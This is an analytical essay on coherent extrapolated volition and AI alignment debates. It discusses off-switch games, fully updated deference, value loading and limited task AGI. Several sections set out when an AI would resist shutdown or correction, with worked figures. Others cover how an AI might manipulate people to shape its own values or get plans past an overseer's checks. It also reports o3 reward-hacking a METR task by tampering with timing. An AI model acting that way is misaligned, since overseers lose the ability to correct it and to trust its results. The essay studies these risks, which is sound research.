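Yudkowsky's main protection against overconfidence is to have the AI stop when the spread (unpredictability) of a wish is too great. This catches uncertainty that the AI knows about. If every model it considers overestimates people's trust in technology, their predictions will be similar, the spread will be small, and the AI will proceed. A good Bayesian reasoner would also consider that all its models might be wrong, but would still need evidence of how wrong they were likely to be.

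### When people influence each other

Yudkowsky thought social interaction was "probably intractable for real-world prediction, but no more so than individual volition". He said no amount of computing power would allow perfect prediction, because quantum events make the future branch. The AI could not know, for instance, that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years. It could predict only general features of the outcome, much as a climate scientist can say that July will be warmer than January in London without knowing which days it will rain.

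But the comparison with polling is weaker when people affect one another. An unexpected event may move millions of people in the same direction, so the errors in predicting them are no longer independent. If the typical error for one person is 30 points, as before, and the errors for any two people have correlation ρ, the typical error in the average of a very large population is about 30√ρ points. With a correlation of only 0.01, that error is 3 points, so an average over eight billion people would be no more accurate than one over 100 people whose errors were independent. For the AI to be 99 per cent sure of an average to within two points, as in Yudkowsky's example, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0007.

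Social processes can also lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that a moral movement wins over 90 per cent of people if it survives its first decade and 30 per cent if it doesn't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The average prediction is 60 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. With more computing power, the AI could describe the two histories in greater detail, but that wouldn't settle which one to count as humanity's wish.

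Yudkowsky accepted that enough spread would make his proposal unworkable, because it would then make no sense to speak of what humanity wanted, even in an emergency. He expected the most obviously necessary measures to be the easiest to predict. This is plausible, since the fate of a movement might change what people believe about property or religion but would hardly change whether they want protection from a deadly plague. The more the AI tried to do beyond such measures, the more its predictions would depend on events that could have gone differently.

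Yudkowsky did not estimate how much computation the extrapolation would take. Extrapolating eight billion people for fifty years each means modelling 400 billion years of life, and the AI would have to repeat this many times to measure how much the results vary. With 1,000 repetitions, the total is 400 trillion years. Using a sample of 10,000 people would reduce the total to 500 million years. But the people in the sample would be growing up among people outside it, so the AI couldn't leave the others out. It could use cruder models for them, but this might introduce a shared error.

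How much detail about a person is worth including remains unclear. Peng and colleagues found that a summary one-tenth as long as a person's full record produced twins that were about as good. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview, the score fell only from 85 per cent to 79. Perhaps most details about people add little, as Yudkowsky suggested. Or perhaps these language models couldn't use the details, in which case a more intelligent system would gain more from them and have to do more work.

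### Would a simulated person be a person?

To predict how Fred would grieve, argue and change his mind over fifty years, the AI might need a model that does much of what Fred's brain does. Such a model might be conscious. If so, the AI would be creating people, possibly putting them through terrible experiences to see how they reacted, and ending their lives when the calculation finished. Even the small sample of 10,000 people, repeated 1,000 times, would involve ten million simulated lives.

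Yudkowsky said readers often asked about this. He replied that he could imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new people in his head, and that an AI could presumably do the same. He accepted that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but he thought the wishes of humanity as a whole might still be predictable, giving the example of 78 to 82 per cent agreement.

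The reply shows that some prediction is possible without creating a person, but not that enough is. People imagine each other only roughly and mostly over short periods, and Yudkowsky himself thought they were too unreliable at it to extrapolate a friend's wishes very far. Nobody knows how much more accurate a model could become before it was conscious.

He also worried that the ban might cause systematic biases, which averaging would not remove. For example, if the AI couldn't model severe suffering in detail, it might make much the same mistake about what each person would learn from suffering.

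The ban might even block the extrapolation on particular moral questions. Yudkowsky's example was what counts as a conscious simulation. The AI would need an answer before it could safely model people in detail, yet he wanted to refer this kind of question to humanity's extrapolated volition. The programmers could supply a very cautious provisional rule, but the more cautious the rule, the cruder the AI's models would have to be. Yudkowsky had no solution in 2004 and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

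## Would a system that understood the task carry it out?

A system that could predict what people would want might still not act on it. Its predictions come from its model of the world, but its choices depend on its goal, and programmers could give it an accurate model and the wrong goal. A good con artist knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. Yudkowsky's proposal needs an AI that treats humanity's extrapolated wish as a reason to act. Critics have long disagreed about whether intelligence alone would produce that motive.

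### Would it do what its makers meant?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers had meant. The title comes from a remark by Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. In a variant from MIRI, the AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore thought that all these stories contradict themselves, because the AI is too intelligent for anyone to outwit, yet believes that being kind to people might mean forcing something on them that they violently oppose. He argued that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

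Loosemore blamed an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI never doubts its conclusions. He argued that a real AI would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its reasoning short. If the programmers told the nanny that the drip resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them. The scenario requires it to answer, "I don't care." Loosemore thought that no coherent mind could know it was fallible and behave like this. He predicted that such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

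Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of the objection in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that the AI could agree with everything the programmers told it. Suppose its utility function counts units of measured pleasure, and it expects 100 from the drip and 60 from ordinary life. When the programmers protest that they meant something else, the AI may already know this, and the two scores stay the same either way. As a commenter explains in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the AI understands that its programmers now consider the goal a mistake, but nobody programmed it to want what they want.

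Whether the AI is making a mistake depends on its goal. If its goal is to maximise measured pleasure, it is correct to believe that the drip achieves its goal, and doubting its own reasoning will not change that. If its goal is to give people what they mean by happiness, that belief is false, and an intelligent AI should find that out. Loosemore is right about an AI with the second goal, but he doesn't show that an AI with the first would switch to the second. It would judge the switch by its effect on measured pleasure and reject it, for the usual reasons an AI has to preserve its goals.

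His better argument concerns "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. The answer depends on how the check works. If the programmers' approval is a score to maximise, rewiring their brains is a very effective way to raise it. If the AI needs permission for every action, it can't rewire them without permission, but somebody has to define "action" broadly enough to include asking a leading question or giving a misleading summary. Checking code could therefore greatly reduce how much of the system has to be right, but would not remove the need to get that part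 right.

Loosemore also thought that the stories assume one kind of machine, which reasons with explicit statements and maximises an explicit utility function. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy most of a large number of weak constraints. Such a system spreads its motives over the whole network, so no single faulty line can ruin them. He pointed out that nobody had built a human-level mind of the first kind, while about seven billion human minds of the second kind already existed. Trained neural networks are closer to the second kind, so the literal-minded genie is a poorer model of them. But human minds are also of the second kind, and people often ignore wishes they understand perfectly well.

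### Installing a goal before the AI can understand it

Bensinger argued that programmers can't avoid the problem by telling the seed AI to adopt the right values once it is intelligent enough to understand them, because somebody has to write that instruction as code. In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he wrote that "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". The finished superintelligence could interpret the instruction correctly, but it doesn't exist yet, and whether it will care about the correct interpretation depends on what the programmers put in the seed.

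Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the task of giving an AI its goals the value-loading problem. He also expected a superintelligence to understand human intentions, and thought the hard part was making it care about them. Timing makes this harder, because programmers should, for safety, install the goal while the AI is still weak enough to correct. But a weak AI may have no concept of a person, let alone of what a person would want after fifty years of reflection, and so nothing for the goal to refer to. If the programmers wait until it has these concepts, it may already be pursuing another goal and be able to resist having it changed.

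The seed AI of the 2002 design would be especially exposed to this problem, because Yudkowsky expected it might become good at programming before most other things. It could then be skilled at rewriting itself while still understanding very little about people. If it improved quickly, the period in which it both understood the task and still accepted correction might last only days.

Bostrom considered giving the young AI a simple temporary goal and replacing it later. The AI would have a reason to resist the replacement, so the programmers would have to keep it weak until then. Another approach is to give it a permanent goal whose content it has to discover. Bostrom imagined an AI told to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. At first it can only guess what they are. As it learns more about the people who wrote the description, its guesses improve and its behaviour changes,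 but its goal stays the same, so it has no reason to resist learning.

The details matter, because an AI that learns its values may be able to influence the lesson. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described such an agent as "selecting the values that it will come to possess". Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to want hospitals or parks. It would score 10 for building hospitals if that is what they want, 90 for parks if they want those, and nothing for building the wrong one. It can ask them honestly, or ask a leading question to which everyone answers "parks":

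| What the answer does | Honest question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the AI's values | 50 | 90 |
| Gives evidence of what people already want | 50 | 45 |

An AI gains by manipulating people if their answer defines its values. If it treats the answer only as evidence, it prefers to ask honestly, because it would learn nothing from a leading question and would be building parks with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

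### A goal that refers to something outside the AI

The external reference semantics of *Creating Friendly AI* would produce an AI of the second kind, one that treats its written goal as an approximation to something outside itself. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI with the goal "traffic on the right" would enforce it regardless of the accident figures. An AI that took this goal as a Dexter programmer's attempt to describe something better would study the figures and might move the traffic to the left. It would regard the change as a correction, so it would have no reason to protect the old rule.

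He wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on an entirely different philosophy, the AI should be able to redesign itself to match. He also thought any real Friendly AI, perfect or not, should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including how independent of them they intended it to become.

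Coherent extrapolated volition has the same structure. Humanity's volition is outside the AI, and the initial dynamic is a first attempt to describe it. An AI built this way would have the motive that Loosemore expected intelligence to supply, since it would treat a protest as a sign that it had misread that volition. The timing problem would also be easier, because a young AI with a poor idea of humanity's volition would aim to improve it.

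But the AI still needs a rule for what counts as evidence. It could give weight to what a programmer says today, what the same programmer says after a week of talking to the AI, or what billions of people do when nobody is watching. These could give it different targets. If the rule is also only an approximation, the AI needs a further standard for correcting it. Eventually it has to use a standard it doesn't question, and the programmers have to get that standard right.

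### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model to show how an AI's uncertainty about its goal could make it accept correction. They started from the observation that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. As Stuart Russell, one of the group, had put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without being certain what the human wants. It can carry out a planned act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

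Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the act is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows the act's true value, the human will allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

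Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the advantage of waiting Δ. If U is the act's value to the human, then

Δ = E[value of waiting] − max(E[U], 0)

which is 6 − 0 = 6 in the example. They proved that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The reason is that free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off, and the human's choice tells the robot whether the act is good.

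This works only if the human's choice depends on the act's value. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of disabling the robot while it waited, regardless of the act's value, waiting would have an expected value of 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. So the robot accepts an interruption because it treats the interruption as evidence about the act's value.

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs more often when less is at stake, and who allows an act with probability

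1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, this human allows the good act about 73 per cent of the time and stops the bad one about 88 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.4. That is well below 6 but still the best option.

A confident robot has less to gain from waiting. The next table uses the same two payoffs but a simpler human, who makes the wrong choice one time in ten:

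| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

Somewhere just below 95 per cent, the robot starts to do better by ignoring the fallible judge. This is sometimes sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, but a superintelligence might consider all of us as unqualified to switch it off as the toddler is.

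According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is very unsure what people want has a strong incentive to wait but will be too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates the human's utilities. The result is similar. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty is not always enough, as the 95 per cent row shows.

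### Why deference lapses

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot has no time to learn. A seed AI would have plenty of time, and its uncertainty would shrink as it learned. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the AI's reason to defer would shrink too, and that an AI able to foresee this might resist being switched off well before it was certain.

Suppose an AI thinks that people want either A or B, with equal probability, and that they know which. A compromise between the two would be worth 40 (the numbers are invented). If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the one they want, which would be worth 60. If these are its only options, it will shut down willingly. But suppose it could also stay on, study people until it knows the answer, and then achieve 95. If it expects to succeed in avoiding shutdown, it will resist while it is still completely unsure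 what people want. If a failed attempt would be worth 0, the AI should still resist as long as its chance of success is above about 63 per cent (60/95).

This would be harmless if the AI was certain to learn the right answer. Arbital accepts that programmers who knew how to write such a goal could let the AI improve itself as fast as it liked. Correction matters because the programmers might have described the target wrongly, and the AI would then become certain of the wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research group, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour and would accept correction on it, but objecting to the paperclips themselves won't help, because the AI has no doubt about making them.

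Programmers can't easily avoid this problem by making the AI's target impossible to learn. If people's behaviour gives the AI no information about its target, it has no reason to defer to them. It would average over its remaining uncertainty and behave as if it had a fixed goal. It would also resist attempts to change how it learns, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed goal would resist a new one.

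Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe that its own reasoning will end up wrong even after taking this belief into account. The entry compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Decision theorists disagree about what the traveller should do, and the entry does not claim that any of their answers would produce an AI that accepts correction.

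The argument depends on how much the AI would gain by resisting. If people would repair it and switch it back on, shutdown might be worth 93 to it instead of 60, and it would resist only if its chance of success was above about 98 per cent. An AI whose goal was nearly right would therefore have less reason to fight its programmers than one whose goal was badly wrong, which is unfortunately the one that most needs correcting.

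Extrapolated volition makes protests especially easy for an AI to dismiss. Its answer is supposed to differ from what people now say they want, so an AI that had misread humanity's volition would expect objections even to a correct reading. If the programmers were horrified, it could conclude that they would have approved if they had known more. A robot that only had to satisfy people's present wishes would find their horror much harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky intended the programmers' control to end at some point, but an AI that became certain too early could end it before they had finished checking.

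### Does a language model already have the values?

Earlier writers assumed that machines would understand human values only late in their development, if people could specify those values at all. Language models then learned to discuss ethics, and in 2023 Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he recalled them saying that it would be hard to write a function that could distinguish good outcomes from bad, and hard to get an AI to care about that function. He thought GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and usually get a reasonable answer.

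In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett replied that GPT-4 generally does what its users intend and doesn't take their words to absurd extremes, though he did not claim that it cared about human values.

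Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He had stressed the complexity of human values because programmers would have to get something equally complex into the AI's preferences, and they didn't know how to put even a simple goal there reliably. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but friction was never the main obstacle to building one. Barnett thought this answered a claim he hadn't made.

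Bensinger conceded the narrower point that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AI would use language so well so early, before it could match people in general scientific ability. He said this had changed some of their models of AI. Early language ability matters for the timing problem because a language model learns a great deal about human wishes before its developers train it to be an assistant, and they can still retrain it at that stage. So they no longer have to install a goal that refers to concepts the system lacks.

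Developers still have to make training attach the system's motives to the right concept. Suppose training tends to favour goals that are simpler to describe, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. With the concepts a model has learned, "do what people would want" might take 20 bits to describe and "do what gets a high rating" 15, making the second 2^5, or 32, times as likely. If further learning shortens both descriptions by 10 bits, the ratio is still 32. Better understanding makes the right goal easier to specify, but it does the same for the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

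A function that is good enough for conversation might also fail when an AI searches for the outcome the function rates highest. If the function mistakes one terrible outcome in a million for a wonderful one, a user who asks about a hundred outcomes will probably never notice. An AI that searches a billion outcomes will find about a thousand such mistakes, and they may be among its top-rated options.

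Barnett's standard was the moral judgement of an ordinary person, and he saw CEV as something to hope for in an ideal world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly aims for AI that follows instructions safely. This depends mainly on a motive to reject "rogue" options and leaves more room for error. By these standards, language models are real progress. CEV requires more, because GPT-4's answers reflect roughly what people think now. In the two-box example, GPT-4 could report that Fred wants box A, but his volition is to have box B.

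### When models know and do otherwise

Present-day models can also do things they acknowledge their users did not want. METR reported in June 2025 that several recent models had cheated on its programming and research tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intent, it answered no.

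This is evidence against the idea that understanding an intention is enough to make a system follow it. It fits Bensinger's argument better than Loosemore's, although o3 is a trained network and not the logical machine that Loosemore criticised. Barnett's observation that models usually do what people mean can also be true, since models can occasionally cheat on tests with exploitable scores and still behave well elsewhere.

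The cheating is weaker evidence about o3's goals. The model may have learned in training that high scores bring rewards, without having any lasting goal. Its later answer doesn't prove that it was considering the user's intention when it cheated. Exploiting a faulty test also doesn't show that a model would resist being corrected or switched off, as the argument about deference predicts for far more capable systems.

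Training could produce this behaviour if cheating passes tests more often than honest work does. Suppose honest work passes 60 per cent of the time, while cheating passes unless the developers catch it. Training will then favour cheating whenever they catch it less than 40 per cent of the time. They can raise that rate for programming tasks by improving the tests. For extrapolated volition, they have no correct answer to compare with, so they might catch very few mistakes. A model trained on their approval could learn to give an account of humanity's wishes that is convincing to them, even if it could work out a more accurate one.

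## Should the first such system be given this task?

In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that the first superintelligence would extrapolate humanity's volition. He still thinks this would be the ideal task for a superintelligence whose makers could reliably give it any goal, but he has long advised against trying it with the first system.

### How Yudkowsky's advice changed

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes CEV as something to attempt with an extremely advanced AI, and only if its makers are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. A project's members might agree to attempt it with their second AI. The entry gives three reasons not to start with it: the AI would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, the goal is strange and recursive, and even a term such as "know more" would be hard to teach. Yudkowsky thought a first attempt might succeed if CEV turned out to be formally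 simpler than it looks and general AI was far enough away to allow a great deal of safety work. If general AI was 20 years away or less, he thought it wiser to build a limited system first and use it to remove the immediate danger.

CEV would then be a plan for afterwards. In Arbital's example, Alice, Bob and Carol can't build a superintelligence but expect Dennis and Evelyn to build one later. They can agree now that Dennis and Evelyn should use it for CEV, and set up checks to hold them to that.

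The change seems to date from the mid-2010s. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (March 2016), Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in limited systems. Wei Dai, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), counts the focus on limited systems as Yudkowsky's third strategy. The first was to build general AI as fast as possible, assuming it would have good values by default. The second was to build a "sovereign", Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. Dai, who had argued against the second strategy for years, credited Yudkowsky with changing his mind but thought the third might be seriously wrong too.

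By 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope for either kind of system. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate. ("Baseline" humans are people without enhanced intelligence.) This goes further than his earlier advice, because it means that waiting would not be enough and people might have to become more intelligent before they tried.

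In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). If so, a project has little reason to choose an ideal goal, since it couldn't make the AI pursue one. *Aligned to whom?*, in the book's online supplement, discusses the choice of goal, but mainly to warn against proposals that would encourage a race. It mentions the CEV of all humankind as a proposal that tries to be fair to everyone and avoids this danger, but acknowledges that people could argue endlessly over the details.

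One argument for giving the first system this task is that it would reduce the incentive to race, since a country has much less to gain from being first if any winner's AI would serve everybody equally than if it would serve only the winner. But this removes the incentive only if rivals trust each other to keep the promise to build such an AI. A government that expected humanity's volition to abolish it would still have a reason to race.

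### What a limited task would change

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie. In one of the site's examples, the order is to paint a car pink. An AI scored on the number of pink cars can always raise its score by painting another, but if the score is 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, a second car adds nothing.

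The makers also have to limit how hard the AI tries. An AI that is 99.9 per cent sure it has painted the car could still raise its expected score by checking again, guarding the car, or painting a spare in case it was mistaken about the first. The makers could, for instance, have it accept any ordinary plan with a 99 per cent chance of success.

A limited system has several advantages over a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, and the task eventually ends. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Its makers also have less to describe. "Cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other harm" is hard to specify, but probably easier to specify than everything people value.

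Yudkowsky explained in *Limited AGI* (2017) that the designers of a sovereign must make sure its search for a plan returns a good one, while the designers of a limited system can aim for "don't run the search". For example, an AI that never considers how to persuade its users can't come across a way to manipulate them. He warned that such limits are harder to design than they look, because an AI can often derive a forbidden ability from more general ones, and almost any task gives it some reason to become more capable.

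Some of these designs are nearly the opposite of the one in the 2004 proposal. A "known-algorithm" AI modifies itself very little or not at all, so it would not be a seed AI. A "behaviorist genie" might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology, but its makers would allow it to model human minds only in very limited ways. It would be less likely to manipulate people or create conscious simulations of them, but it couldn't extrapolate anyone's volition.

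MIRI (2017) described how a limited system might eventually lead to a good future. Developers would first build a "minimal aligned AGI", which would be carefully aligned but have only the capabilities it needed. They would use it for a few science and engineering tasks to develop a technology that could end the period of acute risk. A stable period would follow, in which people could improve their judgement and learn how to align fully autonomous systems. They would decide on humanity's long-term future only after that. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that this was the route to success that would surprise MIRI least, not a plan for MIRI to build such a system itself.

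Yudkowsky thought aiming for a limited system might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He still wanted researchers to study sovereigns first and list everything that could go wrong, because people who begin with limited tasks tend to overlook problems.

The main disadvantage of a limited system is moral hazard. Its owners are tempted to favour themselves every time they give it an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have much power. Because a limited system obeys its owners, they can correct its mistakes, but they can also use it to take over.

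### Is there a suitable task?

A limited system would have to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and others call this a "pivotal act", and their stock example is "burn all the GPUs", meaning destroy the world's advanced computer chips. Dai objected that people would start making new chips the next day and the race would resume. The AI could keep stopping them, but then its task would have no natural end, and it would be acting more like a sovereign.

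Dai also doubted that a small team working quickly and in secret could check its own design. Cryptographers have published security proofs for systems that others broke years later because the proofs relied on false assumptions. Those systems were much simpler than an AI, and the whole research community could examine them. A commenter replied that, with enough care, experts can build systems that are probably quite secure. He would want a team to go ahead if its solution had survived thorough scrutiny, but he thought limited AI was a bad plan in practice because nobody was likely to find such a solution.

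In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky himself argued that neither of two approaches would work on a first try. The first is to build a sovereign AI that wants exactly what people's extrapolated volitions want (CEV), so nobody needs to be able to stop it. He thought this was far out of reach because what programmers would have to teach it is too strange and complicated. The second is to build an AI that wants something slightly different but lets people correct it. He considered this less unworkable than CEV "but still lethally unworkable", because resisting correction follows from ordinary reasoning about how to achieve goals. He compared training an AI to accept correction with training a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training might hold for familiar problems and fail on new ones.

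He also rejected the idea that people could make a pivotal act safe by checking the plan first. Such a plan would rely on facts that the AI had discovered and people didn't know, so they couldn't work out all its consequences. This weakens one of the main advantages of a limited system, its ability to ask for approval. The argument applies less to smaller tasks where people can check the answer, such as finding errors in a safety proof, but those tasks would not directly stop a rival.

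### Predicting orders instead of waiting for them

In a discussion below Arbital's entry, Christiano argued that an AI that waits for human orders would be too slow, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. They would often need advice from other AIs, which would in turn need human decisions. If each question raised three more, a single order would lead to 243 questions five levels down (3⁵).

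He proposed an AI that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction. He claimed that this version could fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or the original, fully supervised version would have failed too. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless. It doesn't take a deep understanding of human values to predict that a person won't give an order that obviously leads to their own death.

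Yudkowsky thought some parts of what people want would be much harder to predict than others. For example, an AI asked to make a burrito could try to limit side effects without predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that a CEV sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious, supervised genie. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case CEV might add only 1 per cent to the difficulty.

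Yudkowsky's other objection was that an AI looking for plans its overseer would approve might find one that would kill him, and correctly predict that he would approve it by mistake. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past a check for objectionable ones, but thought a well-designed system should never do that. They disagreed partly about what Christiano's AI would be searching for, and Yudkowsky didn't think the proposal was specific enough to settle it.

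Christiano's AI extrapolates very little. It predicts what a person would say if asked now, and it sometimes asks. If it made 10,000 decisions and consulted a person about 1 per cent of them, it would get 100 real answers to compare with its predictions. Under CEV, the AI would have no such answers to check its predictions of what people would wish after fifty more years of growth. But by relying on present answers, Christiano's AI would leave people to do most of the moral thinking.

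### Other ways to divide the work

In 2012 Christiano suggested a formal version of indirect normativity, which would define an AI's goal as whatever a simulated deliberation would output. The definition would specify who deliberates and under what conditions. The AI could estimate the result without running the whole simulation, much as a mathematician can know that a huge number is even without writing it out. This would be more precise than asking "what would humanity want?", but it would bind the AI to the definition exactly as written. If the definition accidentally described a person who goes mad after a century alone, the AI would pursue whatever that person wanted after going mad.

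Bostrom discussed two alternatives that refer to morality directly. Under moral rightness, the AI would do whatever is morally right, while under moral permissibility it would follow humanity's CEV only where that is morally permissible. Either might protect a minority, or the artificial minds in Yudkowsky's example of a selfish majority, even if most people's extrapolated wishes would not. But if morality required humanity to give up nearly everything for the benefit of other minds, an AI guided by moral rightness would make it do so, even if people would never accept this. An AI guided by moral permissibility could spare them if that was permissible.

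Both versions require the word "right" to refer to something the AI can work out. On Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that programmers "need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word". In his own theory, a person who asks what is right is asking what they would want if they knew all the facts, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. If he is correct, moral rightness is another kind of extrapolated volition, and somebody still has to decide whose volition to extrapolate. Otherwise, CEV might miss moral truths that don't depend on anyone's wishes. A commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem* was very uncertain about such theories and didn't want humanity to "bet the universe" on any of them.

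The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition, which combines people's present values with little extrapolation. It would be easier to check than CEV because people can say whether a description of their present values is accurate. It also avoids fifty years of hypothetical growth, so it would not have to choose between the two versions of Ana, who wanted opposite things after living the same two lives in a different order. However, the AI would keep most of people's present mistakes, just as it would have kept the ancient Greeks' desire for glorious deaths in battle.

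People could instead reflect on their values themselves, over a long period, with AI as an aid. MIRI's stable period would leave room for this. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill said that developers could train AIs to help users reflect on their own values, and preferred this to promoting a particular moral view. A long reflection needs no model of what people would conclude, because they would actually reach their conclusions, and they could object along the way. But they would follow only one of many possible paths, and an early speaker or a popular book might determine which one. Helpful AIs could push everyone in the same direction without anybody noticing. The process also depends on peace lasting for a very long time.

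Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, an AAAI symposium paper, proposed changing people along with the AI. He described CEV as a "recursively self-modifying optimization algorithm" whose top-level goal doesn't decay as it rewrites itself. Like other critics, he doubted this was feasible, but his main objection would apply even if it was. He thought it wrong to create any agent that decides humanity's fate, because the will to determine our own lives is central to being human. He also thought it wrong to bind a self-modifying AI to goals it hadn't chosen. He compared building the first superintelligence to prevent a bad one with building the first nuclear weapon to threaten anyone else who tried.

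Yudkowsky's 2004 essay partly answers the first objection, since humanity's volition could choose to shut the system down or replace it with one that people control. But the AI would be acting on predicted consent that nobody had given. Someone who values self-determination as highly as Cortese does has no reason to accept that as a substitute for actual consent.

In Cortese's alternative, a seed AI would improve itself in steps. Before each step, it would have to find a way to raise people to about the level it was going to reach, and test whether it had succeeded. Nobody would then be superintelligent compared with anyone else, and people would learn what they would want with greater intelligence by becoming more intelligent. The plan still needs a goal that survives every rewrite, although Cortese claimed it doesn't, because an AI that lost the rule about waiting for people could leave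 them behind. The rule is also a restriction that the AI didn't choose, so it conflicts with his second objection.

It would also be slow. Cortese acknowledged that software is much easier to modify than a brain, and that changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity between a person's past and future selves. If the AI needed a week for its next improvement and people needed five years, each step would take about 260 weeks instead of one, and a rival without the rule would soon overtake the AI.

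Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, partly resembles CEV because it refers to what humanity's moral traditions would endorse after growth. Claude can use this idea when it thinks about ethics, but Anthropic does not ask it to calculate the extrapolated wishes of eight billion people or to rewrite itself accordingly. The company trains the model and can retrain it. Proposals for a constitution for superintelligence are further from CEV in one respect, because they set the principles in advance. Some would favour no species over another, whereas Yudkowsky would start with living people and let them decide how much other beings should count.

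The approaches differ mainly in how much they leave to the AI:

| Approach | Who does the extrapolating | What people must trust | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV sovereign | The AI | Its goal, its predictions and the definition of volition | It acts on a mistaken answer and nobody can stop it |
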